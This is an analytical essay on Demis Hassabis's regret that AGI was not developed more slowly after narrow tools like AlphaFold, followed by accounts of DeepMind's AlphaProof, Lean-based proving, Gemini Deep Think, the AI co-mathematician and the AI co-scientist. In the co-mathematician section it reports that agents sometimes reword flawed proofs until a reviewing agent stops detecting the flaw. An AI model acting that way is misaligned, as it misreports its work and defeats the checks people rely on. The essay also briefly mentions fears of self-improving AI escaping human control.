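Hassabis gave his best-known statement of this preference in an August 2025 interview with the Guardian. He said that, given the choice, he would have kept AI in the laboratory longer and taken on more projects like AlphaFold, which he suggested might have led to a cure for cancer. In a passage reproduced in Briefly's *Demis Hassabis on our AI future*, the interviewer called him both a booster and an apologist for AI, and added that by his own admission this was not part of his initial vision.

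Two other interviewers later read the sentence back to him, and most of the detail comes from his replies. The first was the mathematician Hannah Fry, who presents Google DeepMind's own podcast. In the last episode of 2025 she asked whether something had been lost by not taking the slower route. Hassabis replied that "we lost and gained something", according to the transcript in Versolexis' *The future of intelligence*. He called the slower route his "original plan" from 15 to 20 years earlier, when he was about to start DeepMind and hardly anyone worked on AI. Researchers would have moved towards AGI in small steps, at each one analysing what the system was doing and attending to safety. Meanwhile they would have used the technology to build tools for science and medicine. He gave AlphaFold as the model for these tools, because it uses the same techniques as the general systems, such as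 transformers, but adds parts specific to proteins.

Hassabis gave the fullest version in April 2026, when the journalist Cleo Abram asked him what the field had gained and lost since ChatGPT. He said that in his ideal world, the best scientists would have worked together on the last stages of building AGI in a "CERN-like effort", making sure they understood each step before reaching the goal. (CERN is the European particle physics laboratory, which many countries fund and share.) This might have taken "maybe a decade or even two decades longer", which he thought reasonable given the stakes. In those years developers could have made "many types of AlphaFolds and Isomorphics". The quotations follow the Versolexis transcript, and Financial Express quotes the same passages in nearly the same words.

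Some newspapers obscured where the remark came from. Infobae reported that Hassabis said the sentence about the lab on the podcast, although Fry read it out. Infobae also quotes him as saying at the All-In Summit, a technology conference, that he had spent his career on AI to speed up scientific discovery and improve human health, and that this was the most important thing to do with AI. This mission reason ranks the uses of AI by importance but does not imply that any other use should wait.

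### Delay and sequence

Hassabis's preferred history combines two independent proposals. The first is to build AGI more slowly, so that researchers understand each stage before starting the next. His reasons are safety and scientific rigour, and they would be just as strong if AlphaFold had never existed. The second is to build many specialised systems in the meantime, so that people can benefit from AI before AGI arrives. That would make sense even if companies were building AGI at full speed.

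Press reports tended to pick one or the other. Infobae reported a plea for more care and less haste. Financial Express headed its account "Cure cancer first, then release a chatbot", a much stronger claim than Hassabis made. He did not tell Abram that anyone should have held back a chatbot until a particular cure was ready.

Some invented dates show how the two proposals interact. Suppose the present race produces AGI in 2030 and specialised systems would lead to a group of cancer cures in 2038, eight years later. If careful work delays AGI by fifteen years, to 2045, the cures come seven years before it. The delay alone changes the order, since the cures arrive in 2038 in both cases.

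The delay may also do harm. An AGI built in 2030 might find the same cures by 2033, in which case waiting would harm people who fall ill between 2033 and 2038. Hassabis is in a poor position to dismiss this objection, because DeepMind's founding slogan treats general intelligence as the means of solving everything else. The case for waiting has to be that an AGI nobody understands could do more harm than those years of delay, which is an argument about safety. The specialised systems don't settle that argument, but they make the delay easier to accept. A government that has to wait two decades for AGI will want to know what its citizens get in the meantime, and Hassabis can point to cures, energy and materials. He did not spell out this connection between the proposals, but it is probably the best reason to read his account as an argument about order rather than as two separate wishes.

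The two proposals also partly conflict. Hassabis said that the specialised systems would use the general algorithms that researchers were developing for AGI, as AlphaFold 2 did by relying heavily on attention. If all general research had taken twenty years longer, some of the ideas behind the specialised systems would presumably have come later too. The conflict is smaller if only the "latter stages" of AGI go slowly, as Hassabis put it to Abram, because the specialised systems could then use everything found earlier.

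It is also unclear how far Hassabis wanted to slow the building of AGI, rather than only delay its release. "Left in the lab" suggests a delayed release. On the podcast he imagined work on AGI continuing in the laboratory while the public received the specialised tools, and he did not estimate how much longer that work would take. But the ten or twenty extra years in the Abram interview imply that AGI would be built later.

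### Whether it is an ordering reason

Hassabis compares narrow AI with general intelligence. He describes AlphaFold, a narrow system, as having one purpose "and only that purpose", and he accepts that general intelligence would arrive much later than it otherwise would. His ordering is loose, though, because he says developers could have built the narrow systems "while" they were building AGI. He names no narrow system that must be finished before work on AGI goes further.

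Hassabis praises the order in the history he imagines, but he does not give it as the reason for anything DeepMind did. Earlier in the same interview, when Abram asked why he had chosen protein folding, he gave much the same reasons as on other occasions and added that he could not resist the challenge. In that answer he did not discuss what should come after AlphaFold or wait for it.

Hassabis claimed that slow work on AGI would lower the risk and that specialised systems would bring the benefits forward. He did not say that a cure for cancer or a better battery would make AGI safer. When Abram asked about dangers, Hassabis named people using AI to do harm and AI systems getting out of control as they become more autonomous. His remedies were better guardrails, much more research, and cooperation between the leading laboratories and government AI safety institutes, and did not include tools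 like AlphaFold. In MacAskill's scheme, governments would permit most of the systems that Hassabis wanted early but would not specially encourage them.

Whether DeepMind held anything back is a matter of record, and here the account is weakest.

### The plan and the record

Hassabis dates his plan to around 2010, but he described it at length only after the race had started. He cited no document, budget or decision from those years in either the podcast or the Abram interview. The slogan does date from DeepMind's early days, and it puts general intelligence first. The plan and the slogan are compatible if solving intelligence takes decades and produces useful by-products such as AlphaFold along the way. But the slogan gives no indication that the by-products were supposed to come first. In an October 2026 profile in Mint, he repeated the slogan and said of AI in general, "You have to have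 the tool first".

Sebastian Mallaby's biography, *The Infinity Machine* (2026), draws on more than thirty hours of conversation with Hassabis, but according to Software Engineering Daily's *Demis Hassabis and the Race to Build AI with Sebastian Mallaby* (2026), these began just as ChatGPT set off the AI frenzy. What he told Mallaby about 2010 is therefore also a recollection, from a time when he already had reason to regret how things had gone. Mallaby also used accounts from Hassabis's estranged co-founder and rivals, who have less reason to present the early years as he does. Neither Software Engineering Daily nor Mint, whose profile draws on the book, cites an early document that sets out a plan for narrow systems first. Software Engineering Daily says Hassabis believed at the founding that AGI should be built "safely and deliberately", which is about pace rather than the order of capabilities.

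Mint reports that when DeepMind published its work on Atari games, Hassabis told a staff meeting that the technology would one day win a Nobel Prize. Science was evidently a serious aim years before AlphaFold, although winning a Nobel Prize does not require general AI to wait. Mint also reports that he envisioned the company as a cross between Bell Labs, the American telephone industry's research laboratory, and the Manhattan Project. Bell Labs fits the patient science in his account, but the Manhattan Project fits badly because it was a secret wartime race to build a weapon.

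There is better early evidence that Hassabis wanted to go slowly. Soon after ChatGPT went viral in December 2022, he told Time, "I would advocate not moving fast and breaking things", reversing an old Facebook motto. At about the same time, DeepMind was still withholding its language models while it looked for their faults. Both facts support the idea that he wanted AI to stay in the lab for longer, but they do not show that he wanted medicines to come first.

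In April 2023 Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, announced that DeepMind would merge with Google Brain. In *Google DeepMind*, he and Hassabis presented this as a way to speed up progress and develop more capable systems more safely and responsibly. Hassabis expected the merged group to advance science and make products for billions of people. He told employees in a memo, which appears in The Verge Today's *Google ai deepmind brain merger*, that it could "get to that future faster". Google then built and released Gemini. Hassabis may still have thought that the last stages of AGI deserved an extra decade, but he had agreed to run an organisation whose purpose was to shorten them.

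The strategy of building many specialised systems like AlphaFold has weakened too, as the break-up of the AlphaFold team showed. According to The Decoder, the Gemini-based systems that DeepMind now builds for scientists may eventually automate parts of the scientific process. Specialised work on enzymes, fusion and genomics continues, but general models are taking over work that Hassabis would have preferred specialised systems to do before AGI arrived.

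### Why it did not happen

Hassabis gives two explanations. The first is that language turned out to be much easier than he and other optimists had expected. They thought machines might need one, two or three more breakthroughs to handle language, concepts and abstraction, but transformers with some reinforcement learning (training that adjusts a system according to the rewards its actions earn) proved to be enough. DeepMind and other laboratories already had such systems, but the people closest to them mainly saw the flaws and did not expect the public to find them useful. He credits OpenAI with scaling up and releasing the technology, and doubts that even OpenAI foresaw how popular ChatGPT would be.

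The second explanation is competition. ChatGPT's success set off what he calls a "ferocious" commercial race, with rivalry between the United States and China on top of it. At Stanford in 2026, he warned of a "race to the bottom" among the top laboratories and asked for regulation quick enough to keep up (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026).

These two explanations match the two conditions that Sandbrink and colleagues set for differential technological development, foresight and control over timing. Hassabis says in effect that foresight failed on language and that control failed after ChatGPT. Both claims are credible. A company that kept its chatbot in the lab in 2023 would not have kept chatbots from the public, because OpenAI's was already out. Still, competition is a better excuse for releasing a model than for trying to lead the field. Google is one of the companies speeding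 up the race, and a developer that only wanted to survive could have aimed to follow a little behind.

He also thinks the race has brought benefits. He told Abram that developers cannot fully understand a system until millions of people have tried it. If so, this counts against his own plan, because a small group of scientists working behind closed doors could not have understood each step as thoroughly as his CERN-like effort required. The public now uses models perhaps three to six months behind those in the laboratories, and he thinks society will adapt better to this gradual change than to the sudden appearance of AGI. On the podcast he added that the boom had brought far more resources into the field, that governments now understood AI better, and that he had always dreamed of building the ultimate assistant.

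A sympathetic reading is that Hassabis wanted something better, found that one laboratory could not bring it about alone, and did what he could with the options left. He calls himself "a pragmatic engineer" who has to deal with the world as he finds it. In his favour, he has told much the same story to a newspaper, to an independent journalist and on his own company's podcast, where praising only Gemini would have served Google better. DeepMind also gave away a major narrow system before Google had a popular chatbot.

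Hassabis's regret is probably sincere, at least about the pace of development, because he was urging caution when the race was only beginning. His most important decisions since the start of 2023 have nevertheless favoured speed, and a sceptic could say that expressing regret is an easy way for the head of a competing company to keep the reputation of someone who would have preferred not to race. There is little evidence that narrow benefits were meant to come first beyond his own memory and the example of AlphaFold, which he chose for other reasons.

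### Chief scientist

On 5 August 2026 Hassabis stopped running Google DeepMind day to day and became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, while remaining head of Isomorphic Labs. Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over, with responsibility for developing Gemini. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, which consists of messages to staff from Pichai and Hassabis, Hassabis wrote that AGI felt "close at hand" and that he wanted the time to help influence what came next. He also wrote that he would do more at Isomorphic, because improving human health should be the "No.1 application" of AI. In a public post carried by AFP, he said the new role would let him concentrate on long-term strategy and on accelerating scientific breakthroughs.

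The move is good news for Isomorphic, which had 18 or 19 drug programmes by April. Hassabis told Fortune in May that the company's obvious near-term need was more computing power, though less than an AGI laboratory uses. The effect on science inside DeepMind is less clear, since its science teams now presumably answer to Kavukcuoglu, whose main task is Gemini. Neither Pichai nor Hassabis announced new money, staff or computing power for science. Pichai wrote that Google had to accelerate its work at the AI frontier and shape the future of AGI and science, and that the changes would let it do both.

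Gemini's troubles may explain some of the timing. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reported that the next flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was months behind its June target and that Google had lost several senior researchers. On the same day, Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left to co-found Discovery Loop, which aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. Alphabet is a founding investor and will supply computing power. So as Hassabis turned towards curing disease, Alphabet was also funding the automation of AI research, which MacAskill would put under the tightest control.

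The new arrangement looks a little like the two tracks in Hassabis's account, with narrow systems for medicine and general models, but work on the general models is going ahead at the same time. Earlier in 2026 Hassabis thought AGI was three to five years away, and by October he told Mint it was two to three. If he is right, a medicine that enters its first trials at the end of 2026 will probably still be in trials when AGI arrives.

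He now also gives a reason for hurrying the cures that has more to do with AI's reputation than with which capabilities should come first. In his message to staff, he wrote that it was time for AI "to prove its unequivocal value to the world" and that helping to cure cancer would be the best way. Mint reports that AI's unpopularity in America bothers him and that he sees a cure as the way to change people's minds.

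In November 2026 he spoke to the investor Reid Hoffman on the podcast *Masters of Scale*. A short, unsigned summary in Chinese, Sina's *谷歌AI一号人物哈萨比斯最新访谈* (2026), gives the substance but not his exact words. He again named science, medicine and health as the aim of AI research. He feared that AI systems improving themselves in a closed loop without human review might progress faster than people could control. For now, he wanted developers to prioritise intelligent tools that people can correct and stop, and to leave the question of building conscious entities for wider discussion. This order rests on safety, but it differs from the one he described to Abram. A tool that people can correct and stop need not be narrow, and Google could say that Gemini is such a tool.

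## AlphaProof and Google DeepMind's other mathematics systems

Hassabis would have preferred specialised systems to do much of the scientific work while general intelligence stayed in the laboratory. Google DeepMind's work on mathematics began roughly that way. AlphaProof, which it announced in July 2024, only proves theorems. A year later DeepMind got a better result from Gemini, and most of its mathematics has since relied on that general-purpose model.

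### Lean and formal proof

A proof shows that a statement must hold in every case. Mathematicians usually write proofs in ordinary language and check them by reading, which gets hard when a proof is very long. Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, combined hundreds of pages of reasoning with extensive computer calculations. Referees reviewed it for years but could not certify all of it, according to The Indian Express's *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* (2026), and Hales looked for a way to have a computer check it.

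A formal proof is a proof in a language so exact that a computer can check every step. AlphaProof uses Lean, a programming language and proof checker that Leonardo de Moura developed at Microsoft Research in 2013. Mathematicians have built a shared library of Lean definitions and theorems, so nobody has to start from nothing. This short Lean proof shows that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```
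theorem even_sum (a b m n : Nat)
    (ha : a = 2 * m) (hb : b = 2 * n) :
    a + b = 2 * (m + n) := by
  rw [ha]
  rw [hb]
  rw [Nat.mul_add]
```

The first line names the theorem and introduces four whole numbers. The next line assumes that a is twice m (labelled *ha*) and b is twice n (labelled *hb*), so a and b are both even. The claim, after the colon, is that a + b is twice the whole number m + n. The last three lines are the proof.

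Lean keeps track of the goal, the statement that remains to be proved, which starts as a + b = 2 × (m + n). The command *rw* is short for "rewrite". Its first use replaces a with 2 × m, so the goal becomes 2 × m + b = 2 × (m + n), and the next replaces b with 2 × n. *Nat.mul_add*, a library theorem for multiplying out a bracket, turns the right-hand side into 2 × m + 2 × n. Both sides are now identical, so Lean closes the goal.

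Suppose the writer had mistakenly claimed that a + b = 2 × (m × n). Lean would stop at the last line with an error, because the brackets no longer contain a sum to multiply out. No other steps would prove the claim, because it is false. If m and n are both 1, for example, it implies that 2 + 2 = 2.

Commands like *rw* are called tactics, and they help people build proofs. Lean assembles the steps into a complete record of the proof, and a small core program, the kernel, checks that record against the rules of logic. Lean therefore does not rely on the tactics being correct, and the check is the same whether a person or an unreliable machine chose them.

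The kernel cannot check whether the formal statement is the one somebody meant to prove. In Lean, subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. If a translator uses it in a problem about debts, Lean will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. The kernel could also have a bug. *Formal Conjectures*, a benchmark of mathematical problems in Lean, counts a solution only if the kernel accepts it without forbidden axioms, which are extra assumptions that could make false statements provable. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) adds that this standard depends on the kernel being sound, and mentions an exploit that no longer works.

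### How AlphaProof works

People had written too few formal proofs for a program to learn from. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), the laboratory further trained a Gemini model to translate ordinary problems into Lean statements. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) puts the number of original problems at about one million, from school exercises to Olympiad questions, and the general training set at 80 million, so the translator must have produced many formal versions of each. Even a poor translation can be useful, because if the translator drops a condition and makes a statement false, AlphaProof can still practise by disproving it.

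A second network, the solver, receives the current goal, suggests tactics and estimates how promising the goal looks. *Formal Conjectures* tested a slightly updated version with 3 billion parameters, or weights, which is small for a language model.

The solver's suggestions feed a search modelled on AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess, shogi and Go. In AlphaProof the goal takes the place of the position on the board, and a tactic takes the place of a move. There are far too many possible sequences of tactics to try them all, so the search has to divide its effort between tactics that have worked well so far and tactics that it has hardly tried. In its basic form, AlphaZero's rule is to pick the move with the highest value of

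Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n),

where Q is the move's average result so far, P is the probability that the network gave it, N is the number of visits to the position, n is the number of times the search has tried the move, and c is a constant. Take c = 1 and a position with 100 visits. A move with Q = 0.6 and P = 0.5 that the search has tried 80 times scores about 0.66. A move with Q = 0.3 and P = 0.2 that it has tried only 4 times scores 0.7, so the search tries the weaker-looking move next. As n grows the bonus shrinks, and unless Q improves, the search turns elsewhere.

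In a proof, unlike in a board game, one move can split a position in two. To prove something for every whole number by induction, one proves it for 0 and shows that if it holds for k, it also holds for k + 1. Lean lists these as separate goals, and both must be proved, so a tactic that makes one easy and the other impossible is useless.

When the search finds a proof that Lean accepts, training makes the network more likely to suggest the tactics used in it. A convincing argument with a gap gets no reward. AlphaProof worked through millions of problems this way in the weeks before the 2024 Olympiad, without anyone having to mark the answers.

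When AlphaProof is given a very hard problem, it generates variants of the problem and continues training on those alone, using the same loop. If the problem concerns all whole numbers, for example, a variant might concern only the even ones or involve a weaker inequality. Each variant that it proves moves the network towards methods that may work on the original. This is slow because the system does additional training for a single problem.

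### The 2024 Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school pupils with six problems worth seven points each. In 2024 DeepMind entered AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2. AlphaGeometry 2 solves geometry problems using a language model, which suggests extra points and lines for a diagram, and a conventional program, which works out what follows from them.

Together they solved four problems and scored 28 out of 42 points, the top of the silver-medal range. Gold began at 29, and 58 of the 609 human contestants reached it. AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one in number theory, including the hardest problem of the contest, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem within 19 seconds of receiving it in formal language. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems, which concern counting and arrangement.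 Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, and Joseph Myers, who chaired that year's problem selection committee, scored the solutions.

The comparison with human medallists favoured DeepMind's systems. People translated the problems into formal language by hand, so the systems did not have to interpret the original wording. Contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours, whereas the systems solved one problem within minutes and needed up to three days for others. But the proofs were correct, and Gowers wrote that one of the constructions was well beyond what he had thought was the state of the art.

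DeepMind published the method in *Nature* in November 2025, when the system was more than a year old. According to Nature Asia (2025), its developers acknowledged that it was limited on other kinds of difficult problems.

### Gemini takes over

In July 2025 an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think solved five of the six problems at the IMO. Deep Think is a mode in which the model explores several lines of reasoning at once and combines them. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that the system scored 35 points, enough for gold. It read the official questions, wrote its proofs in ordinary language and finished within the contest's time limit. IMO coordinators marked the proofs by the same criteria as the students' work, though they did not examine the model or how DeepMind had run it. An experimental OpenAI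 model got the same score, but *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) points out that former medallists, not the IMO, graded its work.

Deep Think was a general model, but DeepMind gave it a lot of specific preparation: extra reinforcement learning on problem-solving and theorem-proving data, a collection of good solutions, and some general hints about IMO problems. It no longer needed Lean or a human translator.

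Formal provers still had room to improve. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) lists several from other groups that did well after AlphaProof. Aristotle, from the company Harmonic, also reached gold level on the 2025 IMO problems, and two other systems each solved all twelve problems of the 2025 Putnam competition, a North American contest for undergraduates. DeepMind could presumably have won a gold medal by improving AlphaProof. It chose the general model, but Luong and Lockhart said work on the formal systems would continue.

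Without a proof checker, people have to read the proofs. Aletheia, a research agent that DeepMind built on Deep Think, tried many of the open problems left by Paul Erdős. *LeanMarathon* (2026) reports that of 200 candidate solutions that DeepMind's graders marked, only 13 (6.5 per cent) were "meaningfully correct". Aletheia solved four Erdős problems by itself, but specialists had to sort through a great deal of wrong mathematics.

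AlphaProof Nexus, which DeepMind presented in May 2026 and described in *Science* in October, once again has a computer check the proofs. Its AI agents, programs that work through many steps on their own, run on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, according to Schmitt, Thom and Nikolaus (2026) in *KI in der Mathematik*. The agents write proofs in Lean, read the error messages and try again. In the most elaborate version, they can also use the old AlphaProof as a tool. The system solved 9 of the 353 Erdős problems it attempted, about 2.5 per cent, and 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. Two of the Erdős problems had been open for 56 years. Each solution cost a few hundred dollars in computing, the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *Агент Google DeepMind решил 9 открытых математических задач Эрдёша* (2026).

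DeepMind then tried a much simpler agent on the nine solved problems. It only alternated between asking the language model for a proof and checking it in Lean, and it solved all nine, at a higher cost on the hardest. Because the full system had already solved these problems, the test doesn't show that the simple agent would have solved them in a fresh search. It does suggest that a specialised prover now mostly saves money.

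### The AI co-mathematician

Of DeepMind's mathematics systems, the AI co-mathematician differs most from AlphaProof. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a workbench that runs on standard, commercially available models with no special training. A user discusses a research question with a coordinating agent, which splits the work into parallel streams for literature, computation and proof. Other agents review each report, and a stream is finished only when all its reviewers approve. The user can step in at any time. All the proofs are informal, though DeepMind might add AlphaProof to raise confidence in them.

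Marc Lackenby, one of the first mathematicians to use the system, asked it about an open question in group theory, the study of symmetry. The question was whether every finite group can be defined by a list of rules such that dropping any one of them makes the group infinite. The system produced a proof that one of its reviewing agents had marked as wrong. Lackenby thought the strategy very clever, saw how to fill the gap and told the system, which then wrote a complete proof that the answer is yes. He concluded that the system works best when the user knows the field. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that other users found it less helpful.

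They also had Epoch AI, which runs the FrontierMath benchmark, test the system on Tier 4, a set of problems that professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote as short research projects. Epoch AI entered the problems itself. The system solved 23 of 48, or 48 per cent, a record when DeepMind published the result, while Gemini 3.1 Pro by itself had scored 19 per cent. Zheng and colleagues credit the parallel streams, the reviews and the tools for the improvement. Some of the gain probably came from extra computing, because the usual test limits how much text a model can generate and this one did not.

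Language models are weaker reviewers than Lean, which rejects a proof with a gap however it is phrased. Zheng and colleagues found that an agent that cannot repair a flawed argument sometimes rewrites it until the reviewing agent no longer detects the flaw. They describe this as relatively rare, but say that people may also find such arguments hard to untangle.

### What the change means for the order of capabilities

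AlphaProof was a narrow system, like AlphaFold, so DeepMind could have advanced it ahead of its general models without giving anyone a better chatbot or a tool for breaking into computers. But it was not fully separate from those models, because a Gemini model did the translation that produced AlphaProof's training problems.

Deep Think's mathematical ability can hardly be separated from its programming ability. Two months after the Olympiad, a version of the same model performed at gold-medal level in the world finals of a university programming contest. Lin and Cheng (2025), in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*, wrote that this built directly on the mathematics result, though they don't show how much of the programming skill came from the mathematical training. But anyone who has the model for mathematics can also use it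 for programming, which brings them closer to automating AI research.

The checker, Lean, is a better candidate for early development. It can't write malware, and a larger library of formal mathematics helps people verify other results. But general models now do much of that development too. Mehr News' *هوش مصنوعی گوگل معمای ۹۰ ساله ریاضی را حل کرد*, citing Interesting Engineering, reports Google's statement that teams of Gemini agents had written about 1.8 million lines of Lean to formalise the Weil conjectures, a set of results on counting the solutions of equations. That extension of the library could not have been produced before capable agents existed.

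### DeepMind's reasons for doing mathematics

DeepMind has treated mathematics as a test of reasoning. In a 2024 post it called the IMO a grand challenge in machine learning and an aspirational benchmark, and Luong and Lockhart used similar words in a post a year later. The contest is a good test of whether a model can reason because it has new questions every year and agreed marks. It also attracts attention, as a chess match did in an earlier generation, though neither post gives publicity as a motive.

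Both posts also mention AGI. The 2024 post begins by suggesting that an AGI with advanced mathematical reasoning could open new frontiers in science and technology, and it ends by looking forward to Gemini becoming more capable at mathematics and broader reasoning. So DeepMind already thought its general model should be good at mathematics when AlphaProof was its leading system. Luong and Lockhart hoped that agents that combined fluent language with rigorous reasoning would help advance human knowledge "on the path to AGI".

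In 2026, helping mathematicians became the main reason for this work. Zheng and colleagues call supporting human mathematicians the overriding goal of their design, and they agree with William Thurston that the aim of mathematics is human understanding. Some mathematicians doubt that AI companies are serving this aim. The Indian Express reports that the Fields medallist Terence Tao argued at Caltech on 9 October 2026 that further blind optimisation of problem-solving alone was "actively harmful" to the long-term health of mathematics. Zheng and colleagues share part of this worry. A system can write in minutes a 20-page proof that takes an expert days to check, and they fear a flood of plausible but shallow papers.

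Of the reasons to prioritise mathematics, the one most closely related to safety is that its outputs can be checked. DeepMind wrote in 2024 that formal languages have the "critical advantage" that a computer can verify proofs written in them, whereas models reasoning in ordinary language can make up plausible but wrong steps. This matters beyond mathematics because people can use the work of a system they do not trust. They need to trust only the kernel that checks the proof and the formal statement of what is being proved.

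The benefit disappears if nobody publishes the formal version. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Gemini 4 Agents Proved a 42-Year-Old Maths Conjecture*, reports that DeepMind and the mathematician Carlo Pagano posted two papers in early December claiming, among other things, a proof of a 1984 prediction by Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra about certain algebraic structures. The papers run to 261 pages, and the Lean code was not yet available. Mathematicians can still check the work by reading the papers, though slowly, as Hales's referees did, so Faisal's claim that no outsider can check it is too strong.

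### Whether checkability was ever a reason for going first

One could argue that provers should be developed before AI systems that write critical software, because provers could be used to check that software and make it safer. Engineers can state a safety requirement formally, for instance that a medical pump never delivers more than a set dose in an hour, and a program like AlphaProof could look for a proof that the pump's software meets it. If such provers became good before people let AI systems write the software for hospitals and power grids, governments could require a proof with every program.

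LocalCharts' *The Age of Proofs is over*, a forum post about AlphaProof, accepts that automatic search can find proofs of safety properties, but points out that each proof concerns a model of the system, and that making the model accurate takes people a lot of work. For example, if the model of a drug pump assumes a working clock and the real clock sticks, the proof remains valid but the patient gets too much of the drug. This objection weakens the ordering argument but doesn't defeat it, because a proof about a slightly wrong model still rules out many errors.

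DeepMind did not make this argument in the 2024 post, the 2025 post or the co-mathematician paper, which present checkability as a reason to prefer one method of doing mathematics over another. Checkability also explains why mathematical ability came early, without assuming that anyone planned it. A checker can mark millions of attempts with almost no computation, and reinforcement learning works best with a reward that is easy to compute and hard to fool. No comparable program can immediately determine whether a drug will work, so progress in drug development has to wait for experiments.

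Hassabis has publicly given one clear reason for putting one step before another, but it was about cybersecurity. At the International AI Summit in Dublin in autumn 2026, he said that defenders should be able to use AI systems to fix software vulnerabilities "maybe before they're generally released", as Cybernews' *Google's AI prodigy drops major warning in Dublin* reports. He was talking about who gets access to a capability first, not which capability developers build first. In the same speech he said that the new mathematics people invent on the way to a famous result can be worth more than the result. Cybernews adds, in its own words, that he thought mathematicians' skills were needed more than ever for AI safety. That is a reason to employ mathematicians whether or not machines can prove theorems.

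### The four questions

In the two posts and the paper, DeepMind makes comparisons only within mathematics, between formal and informal proof and between its 2025 and 2024 systems. It does not say in them that theorem proving should come ahead of coding, persuasion or AI research automation.

These documents discuss timing only in terms of progress. Luong and Lockhart stress that computing time fell from days to four and a half hours, and Zheng and colleagues want to speed up discovery. Neither group gives a reason why mathematics should come early rather than late.

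DeepMind says it can reduce the risk of wrong proofs. Zheng and colleagues also discuss harm to journals and peer review, which systems like theirs could make worse. They suggest formal methods as a partial remedy but do not propose putting them in place before the systems spread.

DeepMind offered the Olympiad version of Deep Think to trusted testers, including mathematicians, before paying subscribers, and has so far given the co-mathematician to a small group. Zheng and colleagues treat this small release as a step towards products with much broader access. DeepMind did not slow Gemini's development to let AlphaProof get ahead, and by 2026 AlphaProof was an optional tool for agents that run on Gemini.

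## The AI co-scientist

More than a year before the AI co-mathematician, Google had tried a similar arrangement of coordinator, parallel workers and reviewers on biology and medicine. *Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that proposes hypotheses for scientists to test. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues worked in Google's cloud, research and DeepMind divisions, with partners at Stanford, Imperial College London and the Houston Methodist hospital. The co-scientist runs on Gemini and accepts questions from any science, whereas AlphaFold answers one kind of question about molecules.

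### One question through the loop

The co-scientist consists of several agents, each the same Gemini 2.0 model with its own written instructions and, in some cases, tools such as web search. The developers did not train the model further for the task, so any improvement during a run comes from more computation and from text that the agents pass to one another.

Gottweis and colleagues illustrate the process with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. A scientist asks for a new hypothesis about how ALS might start with phosphorylation of the nuclear pore complex. Phosphorylation attaches a phosphate group to a protein, which can change how the protein behaves. The system turns the request into a plan that records what the scientist wants, such as only new ideas, and how to judge the results. A supervisor agent then allocates tasks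 and computing power among the agents.

The generation agent reads papers it finds online and drafts hypotheses. It also improves drafts by writing imaginary debates between experts, with Gemini writing every part. For example, a draft might propose that an overactive enzyme adds phosphate to a protein in the nuclear pore, the pore then lets the wrong molecules into the nucleus, and the nerve cell dies as a result.

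A reflection agent acts as the peer reviewer. It first does a quick check, without searching the web, and discards drafts that are plainly wrong, unoriginal or unsafe. The rest get a full review against the literature. In the most thorough review, the agent splits a hypothesis into its assumptions and checks each one separately. For the invented draft, it would ask whether the enzyme really is overactive in patients' nerve cells, whether the draft's compound can reach the pore, and whether a leaking pore kills cells. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that the agents may miss paywalled papers and failed experiments, which scientists seldom publish. The reflection agent could therefore approve an idea that a laboratory has already tried without success.

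The ranking agent runs a tournament between the hypotheses, with ratings borrowed from chess. Each new hypothesis starts on 1,200 points. In the standard Elo system, when hypothesis A meets hypothesis B, A's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400)),

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. Afterwards A's rating becomes R_A + K × (S − E), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets how far one result can move a rating. Take K = 32, a common value in chess. A newcomer on 1,200 that meets a favourite on 1,400 has an expected score of about 0.24. It gains 24 points if it wins and drops about 8 if it loses, so a surprising result counts for more.

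Gemini also judges which hypothesis wins each match. It simulates a debate of several turns for highly rated pairs and makes a single comparison for the others, which takes less compute. A proximity agent groups similar hypotheses so that the system can remove duplicates and match similar ones against each other.

An evolution agent tries to improve the leading hypotheses by combining, simplifying or extending them, and the new versions also enter the tournament. A meta-review agent looks for recurring faults in the reviews and debates. If many ALS hypotheses fail because nobody could test them in living cells, it can add a warning about this to the other agents' instructions for the next round. At the end, it writes the scientist an overview of the best hypotheses with suggested experiments. The scientist can step in at any point with a criticism or a rival idea.

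### What the ratings measure

*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026), the journal version, appeared in *Nature* on 19 May 2026. It reports the ratings across 203 research goals, with each run divided into ten equal parts. Hypotheses from the later parts scored higher, and the ratings had not levelled off by the end. On 15 hard biomedical goals set by seven specialists, the system's ideas eventually outscored those of other AI models and the specialists' own best guesses.

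These scores show that Gemini rates the later ideas higher, but not that the ideas are better. The developers found that higher-rated answers were more often right on a set of difficult science questions with known answers. But research hypotheses can't be checked against known answers, and because the same model generates and rates them, it may miss its own errors.

In a small blind test, human specialists compared the output of four AI systems on 11 of the 15 goals. They ranked the co-scientist first overall, with an average place of 2.36, where 1 is best and 4 is worst. The preference was slight, since the average place of four systems is 2.5 if there are no ties. The specialists gave the co-scientist's ideas 3.64 out of 5 for novelty and 3.09 for impact. Gottweis and colleagues note that newer reasoning models came close to the system's ratings with much less computing.

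### Leukaemia drugs

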